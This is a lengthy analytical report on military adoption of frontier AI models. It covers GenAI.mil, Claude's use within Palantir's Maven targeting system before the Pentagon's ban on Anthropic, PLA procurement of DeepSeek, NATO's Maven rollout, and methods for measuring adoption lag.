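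In an April 2026 survey by WalkMe, which is owned by SAP, more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand, and only 9 percent trusted AI with complex tasks. The respondents were not military staff, and WalkMe has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that helps companies get employees to use new tools. Still, the survey is a reason to doubt that someone who has logged in once has changed how they work.

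Glassman put little weight on the user total. He did not expect it to reach 100 percent, because many of the department's people are mechanics, "turning wrenches" rather than typing all day. He was more interested in efficiency gains, but he doubted that the department would have "cold, hard metrics" for all of them. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word.

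His comparison is fair for small savings scattered over many tasks, but the department could still measure much of the platform's use and effect. Michael said the department already does case studies of how people use the platform, and Hegseth's January memo ordered the CDAO to track usage and mission impact. GenAI.mil's managers can count unique users and prompts, so they could probably calculate how many of December's new users were still using it in June. They could also count how many agents were still running a month after being built. For reports to Congress, the department could time two similar teams, one with the tool and one without, and have a reviewer grade the results without knowing which team produced them.

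## Reports of use in planning and targeting

GenAI.mil's users mostly do paperwork, so user counts are weak evidence of use in military operations. The best public evidence of mission use concerns the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US commands use to follow a battle and choose targets. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven until the Pentagon banned Anthropic in 2026 and replaced the model. Journalists reported that the military had used Claude in a raid in Venezuela and in strikes on Iran, and officials have since confirmed part of these reports.

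### How a target moves through Maven

The name Maven refers to two generations of technology. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to build software that could detect, tag and track objects and people in images from drones, aircraft and satellites. Cameron Stanley, who led the project before he took over the CDAO, said in a public demonstration in March 2026 that the project began because people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things.

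The later Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that joins separate military systems and intelligence sources in one interface, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Officers see the data, from weather to troop locations, on a shared map. Stanley said it spared commanders from checking eight or nine systems every day. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that in September Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

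In the workflow Stanley demonstrated, a user chooses which kinds of data to show on the map. When something of interest appears, the user turns it into a "detection" with three mouse clicks and moves it into a workflow for decisions. Maven then proposes courses of action, and staff compare the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. They can act on their choice without leaving the system. DefenseScoop reported that the platform has cut the time between spotting a target and firing on it from hours to minutes or less.

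The older image software works at the start of this sequence, picking objects out of pictures, while a language model like Claude mainly handles text. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. Claude turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable intelligence. It had no connection to weapons, so it could not issue a command to fire.

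Published accounts of Stanley's demonstration do not identify the software behind each step, so it is less clear what produces the courses of action in the middle of the sequence. A language model could draft them, but a conventional program can also match weapons to targets, as in the Air Force's DASH experiments.

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse, and image software labels the truck a missile launcher. An analyst then asks a language model to summarize a month of reports about the warehouse. The image software has made a mistake if the truck is a water tanker, and the language model has made one if its summary leaves out a report that families are sheltering in the warehouse. A news story that "AI" chose the target would fit either case, although the two programs fail for different reasons and entered service years apart.

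The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report, states that Maven uses AI to help identify targets for strikes. Maven's image software did this years before the system included any language model, so the statement is not evidence that the military had adopted a frontier model.

### From five commands to all of them

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a particular function. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every combatant command was using the platform by March 2026. NATO had also bought its own version by then.

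James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy research chief, gave the most recent user count, saying that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by late September. He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and said the department was extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

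Mazol did not say whether he was counting accounts or regular users, though his description of people rushing to "sign up" suggests accounts. An officer who opens the map to check the weather also counts as a Maven user, but may never type a question to a language model. Even so, Maven's 100,000 users, about 3 percent of the department, are better evidence of mission use than GenAI.mil's 1.7 million, because Maven was built for operations.

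On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that status is as permanent as a Pentagon program can get. Feinberg also moved management of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, to the CDAO.

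Palantir said in 2024 that Project Maven had already become a program of record at the geospatial agency in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). A researcher could therefore find two dates for when Maven became permanent: 2023 for the agency's program, or 2026 for Palantir's platform.

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the new status was mainly a signal to the military services to organize training and maintenance, which they had not done. She also believed Maven had grown quickly because it had little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly as a formal program. By her account, tens of thousands of people were using the platform before there was formal training. A measure that counted Maven as adopted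 only once it had program status would have missed most of its growth.

Program status would also be the wrong measure of adoption for Claude, the model inside Maven. Feinberg signed his memo to make Maven permanent four days after the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, from all their systems.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American. Palantir hosted Claude in its secure environment and offered it to defense agencies for use with data classified up to Secret. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District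 of California in the lawsuit over the ban, lists these dates among the undisputed facts.

Claude may have reached operations soon after it became available. In April 2026, three federal appeals judges wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had begun using it in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges were deciding whether to suspend the ban, so the sentence is background and not a finding about what the model did. "In connection with" could also cover research done far from any battlefield. But if the judges were right, mission use began more than a year before journalists linked Claude to a particular operation.

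Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems on 16 February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Taken literally, this conflicts with other evidence. The Army's CamoGPT had run open models on the Secret network, and a month before the Axios article Microsoft had announced GPT-5.2 in its Secret and Top Secret clouds. Axios probably meant that Claude was the only frontier model people could use in their classified tools, to which Palantir had connected it. Microsoft and the Pentagon therefore gave conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI's models were available on classified networks in early 2026.

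### The reports from Venezuela and Iran

The first operation that journalists linked to Claude was the January 2026 US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Axios reported on 13 February that the military had used the model during the raid, but did not name its sources or describe the task. "Used during the raid" could mean that an analyst questioned Claude about incoming reports that night or, in a loose but common usage, that a planner had it summarize documents weeks earlier.

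The Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic gave the reports indirect official support. On 2 March Emil Michael wrote that "during a time of active military operations" the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems". He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports operations. Michael did not identify the operation, but the exchange took place before 27 February, which fits the Venezuela raid. The complaint makes sense only if the military was using Claude for an operation, but it does not show what Claude did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company had no objection.

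The reports about Iran came within days of the ban. According to Capital Brief, sources told The Washington Post that Claude was still a key part of the campaign because it was embedded in Maven, which was providing real-time targeting and target priorities. CBS News also reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the war after the ban (Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). This did not breach the ban because President Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products.

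The Post reported that Maven provided the targets and priorities, and that Claude was one part of Maven. That account is consistent with Claude ranking targets or only condensing reports for the people who ranked them. According to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the BBC later described Claude's role in Maven as analyzing intelligence data, which is closer to Kahn's description than to a model that selects targets.

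The firmest confirmation came on 17 March, when Stanley said on the record that it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). He was the official responsible for the software and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the military's dependence on a company it had just banned. His statement establishes mission use, but not which tasks Claude performed or whether it affected any decision to strike.

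In September Stanley said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number has the same weakness as evidence about Claude. It is a count of strikes in a campaign that used Maven, and Maven's map, image software and workflow tools could account for most of the help. Stanley gave no estimate of how many targets the military could have struck without Maven. However, Claude was probably the language model in Maven throughout those 38 days, because the strikes had begun by 5 March and the period therefore ended by mid-April, before Stanley expected the replacement to start.

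A former senior defense official worried that Stanley's public demonstration had led people to conclude that AI was running the war, and told DefenseScoop, "It isn't." The official thought the important question was whether the Pentagon would turn Maven from a platform that informs commanders into one that directs forces. According to the official, staff now use Maven to come up with targets, then pass them to people for review. With Maven as a program of record, the targeting itself could, in theory, take place there.

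Few people outside the Pentagon could clarify what "used" means in these reports. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read those scores either, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Detailed records of use would have to come from the Pentagon or perhaps from Palantir.

In the spring of 2026, DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether making Maven a program of record might disrupt their use of it. Northern Command and Transportation Command said they expected no problems. Southern Command, which covers Venezuela, offered only a general remark about technology. Central Command, which covers Iran, referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. The former official found that reason unconvincing because Defense Secretary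 Hegseth was posting videos of strikes on Iran online.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, in the same memo that set the 30-day goal.

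At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide the model. Congress created the supply chain risk label with hostile sabotage in mind. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

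Because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, two courts heard the company's lawsuit. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the district court in California found one designation unlawful on 27 August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. The department kept moving its classified work to other suppliers throughout the litigation.

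### What the removal revealed

The ban gave outsiders a rare way to judge how deeply the military had integrated a frontier model. Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. Kahn expected the surrounding work to take much longer, because each connection had to be removed separately, the replacement needed security approval, and people had to learn how the new model fails. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon, she said, takes "months and months and months".

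Events partly supported both of them. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Janes). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent).

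These dates imply that the department took roughly 7 to 19 weeks after the ban to replace Claude in Maven, its main targeting platform, in wartime. By Stanley's estimate, the transition could not start before about 17 April, in week 7. If "months" meant at least two, it was over by about 10 July, in week 19. The department still missed the 180-day deadline for the remaining tenth of the work.

The Pentagon's behavior during those weeks is better evidence of dependence than anything officials said about it. In his memo of 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat to national security and warned that the company might disable the model during a war, but the military kept using it against Iran. Either removing it at once would have been too disruptive, or officials took the threat less seriously than the memo suggested. The district judge leaned toward the second explanation,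 noting that two days after writing the memo Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Both explanations could be true, and Stanley's comment that even starting the transition would take more than a month supports the first.

Several things made replacing Claude faster than a first adoption would have been. Microsoft had held approvals for OpenAI's models at Secret and Top Secret since early 2025, so at least one alternative did not have to start the security process from scratch. Palantir had already connected Maven to its data and users. The department also had practice replacing models, because Anthropic changes Claude by training a new model rather than patching the deployed one, and the Pentagon and the cloud provider test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT was a bigger change than switching between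 Claude models, but it followed a similar routine.

The speed at which ChatGPT replaced Claude in Maven is a poor guide to how fast a frontier model can enter military work for the first time. Palantir and its customers had spent years building Maven by then, and most of the work that made the switch quick took place while Maven was using Claude or before it had a language model at all.

Intelligence and targeting staff were using ChatGPT in Maven, on classified networks, months before the department opened it on GenAI.mil for unclassified office work on 31 August. Maven came first because it urgently needed a model, while GenAI.mil already had Gemini. This order is the reverse of the one usually assumed, in which a model starts with paperwork and moves on to operations once people trust it.

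Michael did not say what the remaining 10 percent referred to. It could be a tenth of the systems, the users or the volume of work. Kahn had predicted that heavy users with customized workflows would be most exposed to the change, and work of that kind may have been the last to move. "All DoW systems" may also have had exceptions. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

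By October the move seemed complete. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had "already" replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar was well placed to know, but his company sells Maven and would not gain from reporting a problem. The change could also do damage that nobody notices at first. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. Officials have published no error rates from before or after the switch to show whether this happened.

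### Tests and audits

Maven's language models go through some testing. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, before the department approved a new Claude model for operational use, staff gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. The court described the method but gave no scores, so outsiders know that Claude passed but not how well it did.

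The Pentagon's operational testing office, which the department halved in 2025, tests weapons and other systems under realistic conditions, and the inspector general and the GAO can audit programs already in use. None of the three seems to have published findings on the accuracy of Maven's language models or their effect in Venezuela or Iran. Feinberg wrote that making Maven a program of record would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". When he wrote this, every combatant command was already using the platform, and the military was using it in a war.

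The former senior official suspected that a system put together so quickly had security flaws and asked how the department knew it was secure. A similar question applies to the system's accuracy. Testers could check how often the image software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. They could give the language model a set of reports containing a planted warning about civilians and count how often its summary includes the warning. They could also measure how long officers take to approve a strike when they check the summary against the original reports, and compare that with the minutes officials now quote for Maven.

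## Comparing countries that leave different records

Outsiders can trace Claude's use in Maven because American officials spoke about it on the record and a court set out the facts. The evidence for other militaries is thinner. Researchers rely mostly on procurement notices, patents and academic papers for China, and mostly on the alliance's own announcements for NATO.

Analysts have described both China's and NATO's adoption of military AI as fast. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is "moving quickly" to develop and deploy military AI. Their evidence is what the PLA has asked suppliers for. CSET also calls NATO's adoption of AI decision-support software "rapid" in a notice about an op-ed by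 its researchers, published after NATO had signed a contract and installed the system. Because a request comes before a contract, the two claims refer to different stages of adoption.

### Counting Chinese notices

The PLA posts many of its requests for bids, and some of the resulting awards, on a public website. CSET has published two large counts of these documents, both covering January 2023 to December 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests related to AI, a category that included autonomous vehicles, robots and virtual reality as well as language models. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 awards.

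Both counts stop just before DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became famous in January 2025. Three later counts concern DeepSeek. Haver (2025) searched procurement records in *Artificial Eyes*, written for the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. Cheung and Lau (2025) did the same in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Reuters made its own, smaller check, which The Jerusalem Post carried.

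| Period | What the researchers counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 to Dec 2024 | PLA requests related to AI | More than 9,000 | Probasco and colleagues |
| Jan 2023 to Dec 2024 | PLA awards related to AI | 2,857 | CSET |
| Up to late May 2025 | Mentions of DeepSeek in PLA and defense-industry records | Over 150, with duplicates | Haver |
| Six months of 2025 | PLA notices asking for tools built on DeepSeek | Dozens | Cheung and Lau |
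| 2025, up to October | PLA tenders seen by Reuters | 12 indicating DeepSeek, 1 naming Alibaba's Qwen | The Jerusalem Post |

The share of notices that involve a language model is harder to establish. Probasco and colleagues chose not to calculate it, because some requests are too vague to sort and others combine several techniques. For DeepSeek, the share depends on the denominator. The PLA's website carries about 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau, so a few dozen DeepSeek notices in six months is fewer than one in 30,000. But Cheung analyzed only several hundred tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and dozens out of several hundred could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percent.

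Other researchers can't easily check these figures. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, and CSET's researchers say the requests they studied are no longer online. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that PLA and defense-industry procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, which Reuters could not verify either (Taipei Times, 2025). Haver had published the same figure a week earlier and warned that it counted some documents more than once. If the official was using Haver's count, the two figures are one piece of evidence. China's defense ministry dismissed the Reuters story as "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

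### From DeepSeek's release to the first notice

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason through problems, on 20 January 2025. The earliest notice Haver found naming the company dates from February, but Haver doesn't give the day. The lag was 12 to 39 days from R1, or 37 to 64 days from V3. Measured from R1, the PLA may have beaten the Pentagon's 30-day goal, but only if a request for a model counts as deploying it.

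The PLA was interested in language models before February. In October 2024 it asked for GLM models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, to run on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by two US House committees. TRS, a Chinese data company, reported that it had rebuilt its "Tuotian" model on a DeepSeek model in April 2024. It listed two PLA universities among the customers for an intelligence tool derived from Tuotian. Haver cautions that such companies have reason to exaggerate, but if TRS is right, some PLA staff may have had a DeepSeek-based tool months before R1 existed.

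A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it, that anyone cleared it for a military network or that soldiers used it. In November 2024, a body that was probably part of the PLA requested a generative AI system to give early warning of infectious diseases. A month later, the published results ranked Zhongke Wenge first. The public record that Haver describes ends there, at roughly the stage where the American record of a contract award begins.

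A single purchase can also be mistaken for several. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province seeking a cyber range, a network for practicing attacks, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a cyber range notice with the same two phrases, but date it 10 July. These could be two projects, or one that the PLA advertised twice. The wording is also loose enough that the supplier may have used a different model.

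The earliest dated report of actual use appeared on 23 March 2025, 62 days after DeepSeek released R1. The South China Morning Post reported that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). These roles were closer to what most people do on GenAI.mil than to targeting. In their November 2026 report, the House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

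Papers and patents reveal a little more about what researchers do with models, but they are no better for dating adoption. In June 2024, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting Meta's Llama 13B for intelligence work. This shows that they ran the model, but not that any analyst relied on the result. Patent applications are weaker evidence because inventors often list every model that could fill a role. A September 2024 application for a tool that summarizes intelligence names ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Claude, along with several Chinese models.

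Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In those cases an American model contributed to Chinese military research although the PLA never bought it, accredited it or opened it to staff, and none of the five endpoints would capture this contribution.

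### NATO and France

NATO's record has fewer documents but better dates. The alliance bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining what it needed, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, its communications and information agency. The requirement therefore dates from about September 2024. NCIA called the purchase one of the fastest in NATO's history. NATO bought from Palantir without a competition, and Maven was already in use in nine member countries, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Both facts probably saved time.

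When NCIA announced the purchase on 14 April, it expected Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, to start using Maven within 30 days. Staff first used it in an exercise that May, between five and ten weeks after the contract. However, the colonel in charge told the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), NATO's training center in Norway, that the first real test would be a larger exercise later in the year.

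A year after the contract, NATO had installed Maven at its top military headquarters in Belgium and at a second headquarters in the Netherlands, but not yet at a third in Norfolk, Virginia. Norfolk's deputy commander said, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

NATO declared Maven fully capable in technical terms on 22 June 2026, 15 months after the contract. By the end of June, its security board had granted the system full accreditation for NATO's classified network. Col. Arnel David, who directs the project, said this allowed NATO to use Maven for everything, "including exercises, missions, and activities", according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). His statement suggests that the earlier approvals were narrower.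 If so, NATO first used Maven in an exercise a year before the system was fully accredited.

In July David put the number of users at more than 10,000, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. By 30 November Maven was open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, but not yet to the rest of the alliance. David said senior officers were convinced and the difficulty was his own peers, who preferred to stick with PowerPoint, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. The same article dates Maven's "initial" operating capability to 2026, although NATO had announced full capability in June.

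These dates are for Palantir's platform, not for a frontier model. The slide deck *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), by the chief data officer at NATO's military headquarters, lists the language models in NATO's Maven as Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama. Mistral sells Small as a lighter, cheaper model, not as its most capable. The deck does not list version numbers, so there is no release date to count from.

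France's record gives the date of a planned trial and little else. The French Army has developed a language model for staff officers, called Berthier. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reported that a French command system would be piloted in June 2026. When an army builds its own model, there is no public release from which to measure adoption lag, so the lag can only be measured from the start of the project or the release of whatever model the army built on.

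Ukraine presents the opposite problem, with strong evidence of mission use but none of a language model. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes Delta, Ukraine's command system, as the only one in Europe that joins sensors, weapons and units across a country's whole armed forces. Commanders use it to direct artillery and drone strikes. Probasco and colleagues list Delta beside Maven and Israel's Lavender and Gospel as AI decision-support systems. A country could have several systems on such a list without having adopted a frontier model.

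### The closest comparisons

Of these cases, only the United States has public evidence for all five endpoints. The evidence on China is fullest for the period before the contract, and the evidence on NATO is fullest for the period between the contract and the rollout.

| Endpoint | United States | China | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract award | Dated notices, such as OpenAI's of 16 June 2025 | Requests naming DeepSeek from February 2025, and some awards | Maven, 25 March 2025 |
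| Accreditation | Dated announcements, mostly by companies | No dated decision in the studies | Full accreditation by 30 June 2026 |
| Pilot access | NIPRGPT and other chatbots, from 2024 | Trials that researchers mention without dates | First exercise, May 2025 |
| Enterprise rollout | GenAI.mil, 9 December 2025 | No announced rollout in the studies | All of Allied Command Operations by 30 November 2026 |
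| Mission use | Claude in Maven, confirmed in March 2026 | Press report of non-combat use, 23 March 2025 | Authorized by June 2026 |

The United States and NATO are the best match because both bought the same Palantir software. The Pentagon got Maven to every combatant command within 22 months of its May 2024 contract, and NATO got it to everyone in Allied Command Operations within 20 months of its own contract. Both figures are upper limits, since each rollout may have finished before anyone reported it. The two-month difference is too small to show that either was faster. The starting points also differ, because the American commands had used earlier versions of Maven for years, while NATO bought a product that the Americans had already tested in operations.

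The fairest comparison with China uses models that anyone can download, because neither army had to wait for a company to sell it one. The Army Enterprise LLM Workspace apparently offered Meta's Llama 3.3 about five months after the model's release. The report that the PLA was using DeepSeek came about two months after R1's release. China looks faster by these dates, but the American date is for a service open to a whole army, while the Chinese date could refer to use in a few offices. If the U.S. Army had let one team try Llama 3.3 in January, outsiders would not necessarily know.

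The evidence doesn't support a ranking of the two countries. It supports the narrower claim that some PLA units asked for DeepSeek within weeks and that others, or perhaps the same ones, were reportedly using it within about nine weeks. A writer could also choose figures that favor the Pentagon. If GenAI.mil opened with Gemini 3 Pro, about three million Americans got access to a frontier model 21 days after its release, and nothing in the Chinese record matches that.

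### Downloadable models

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military unit can copy them and run the model on its own computers. McFaul and Bresnick identify this as one of two ways the PLA gets civilian AI. The other is contracts with companies outside the traditional defense industry. Copying the weights in principle removes several of the delays that American forces have faced. The unit doesn't have to negotiate a price or a usage policy with the developer, and the developer can't withdraw the model later. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic could hardly have arisen over a model that the department had already downloaded.

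American forces have also used downloadable models, for NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. In the fall of 2023, DataExa, a Chinese defense contractor that supplies the PLA, announced a military model that it had probably built with Llama and other downloadable models.

However, although the PLA can download a free model without a contract with its developer, it still contracts with companies for hardware and tools to use the model. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export rules bar from sale to China, to do research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. In January 2026, according to IANS, the PLA was seeking servers for a command system that could run both. Cheung and Lau found that private firms had won most of the contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, earns much of its revenue from selling AI hardware to the PLA and defense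 companies.

The PLA must also decide whether a model is safe and good enough. Chinese military researchers have pointed out that R1 is too large for small drones, and that the more compact V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others worry that open-source software could expose code or leak data, and DeepSeek's supporters have proposed extra layers of verification in response. Such checks take time whoever made the model. At NATO, full accreditation took about 15 months from the contract, even though both language models on Gustave's list are downloadable. Much of that work concerned Palantir's platform and NATO's data, which a free model doesn't simplify. CSET's summary of a September 2026 report on coalition operations describes the main obstacles to sharing AI decision-support systems among allies as political or bureaucratic.

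Downloading also makes adoption harder to date, because a unit that copies a model onto a spare server has no reason to publish a notice. *AI on the Frontline*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, counts bottom-up "shadow" use, outside any official program, as one of four ways that armed forces take up AI. The first Chinese notice for DeepSeek may therefore have come after the first use, which would make the lag measured to that notice too long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee was worried about American firms using Chinese models, but the same practice complicates research on the PLA, because a search of its notices for "DeepSeek" would miss a request for Tuotian.

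## How the measured lag changes with the endpoint

A lag is a subtraction. If S is the start date and T(k) is the date of endpoint k, the lag to that endpoint, in days, is

L(k) = T(k) − S

A lag is one date subtracted from another, so two people who report different lags for the same model have almost always picked different dates. They may disagree about the endpoint, the start date, what to time and how many people an event must reach before it counts.

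### Choosing what to count

ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, 1,370 days after its public release, 441 days after OpenAI's Pentagon award and 203 days after OpenAI announced that it was bringing ChatGPT to the platform. The first interval measures how far soldiers trailed civilians, the second how long the company and the department took to deliver what the department had bought, and the third how long staff waited for the promised tool.

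Some of the work starts before any of these dates. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months on the isolated Top Secret system that ran GPT-4. The project therefore began around November 2022, four months before OpenAI released the model. A lag measured from the release date leaves out that preparation, so a supplier that started early can appear to have worked quickly.

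The measured lag depends on whether an analyst tracks a model version such as GPT-5.2, a product such as ChatGPT, or a kind of capability, such as any chatbot on the unclassified network. Staff got a chatbot 19 months after ChatGPT's public release, when the Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, and they got ChatGPT itself after 45 months. Outsiders cannot measure the lag for the model version behind ChatGPT Mil because the Pentagon has not named it. The capability lag best describes the wait of a clerk who wants a regulation summarized and may not care who made the chatbot. Testing Hegseth's 30-day goal requires the version lag because the goal concerns the latest models.

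The measured lag depends just as much on the share of users chosen as the endpoint. GenAI.mil was open to about three million people from its first day, 9 December 2025, so the lag from opening to access was zero. Half of them had tried it by about day 185, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the number at 1.5 million. Near-daily use had still not reached half by day 287, when his deputy, James Mazol, put the number of near-daily users at about 500,000, or a sixth.

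### Late, undated and out-of-order events

Near-daily use by half the department had not happened by 22 September, so the lag to that endpoint was "more than 287 days". Statisticians call such a value censored. Leaving out censored values makes adoption look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing.

Models from three of the four companies with 2025 awards reached GenAI.mil. Gemini arrived 148 days after Google's award, Grok 413 days after xAI's and ChatGPT 441 days after OpenAI's, an average of 334 days. That average leaves out Claude, which never arrived, although Anthropic signed a similar agreement. The median can include Claude by ranking it last, which gives 427 days, midway between 413 and 441.

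The Pentagon had planned to add Claude to the platform, but it banned Anthropic on 27 February 2026, 228 days after the award. Recording Claude's lag as "more than 509 days" in early December would wrongly imply that the department was still working on adding it. It is more accurate to record 228 days of waiting followed by a cancellation.

For some events, only a range of possible dates is known. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven between about 17 April and 10 July 2026. If ChatGPT was among the replacements from the start, its lag from OpenAI's award to mission use was between 305 and 389 days. An announcement date sets only an upper limit on the lag. Microsoft (2025) announced a Secret-level approval in April that had been granted in early February. Assuming the approval covered GPT-4o, the model's lag was about 270 days to the approval and 338 days to the announcement.

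Endpoints also may not always come in the usual order. The gap between two endpoints is the same for any start date, because the start date cancels when one lag is subtracted from another, giving L(j) − L(k) = T(j) − T(k). On the dates above, ChatGPT reached Maven 52 to 136 days before it reached GenAI.mil, whether the lags are measured from the award, the announcement or the release.

GPT-4 took a similar path. It went live on the Top Secret cloud on 2 May 2024, 102 days before Microsoft announced approval of its OpenAI service on Azure Government, the company's unclassified government cloud. A Microsoft executive told Manson that about 10,000 people could in theory access the Top Secret version, though it was not yet accredited. The Top Secret accreditation came in January 2025, weeks before the Secret approval, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for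 all defense operations* (2025).

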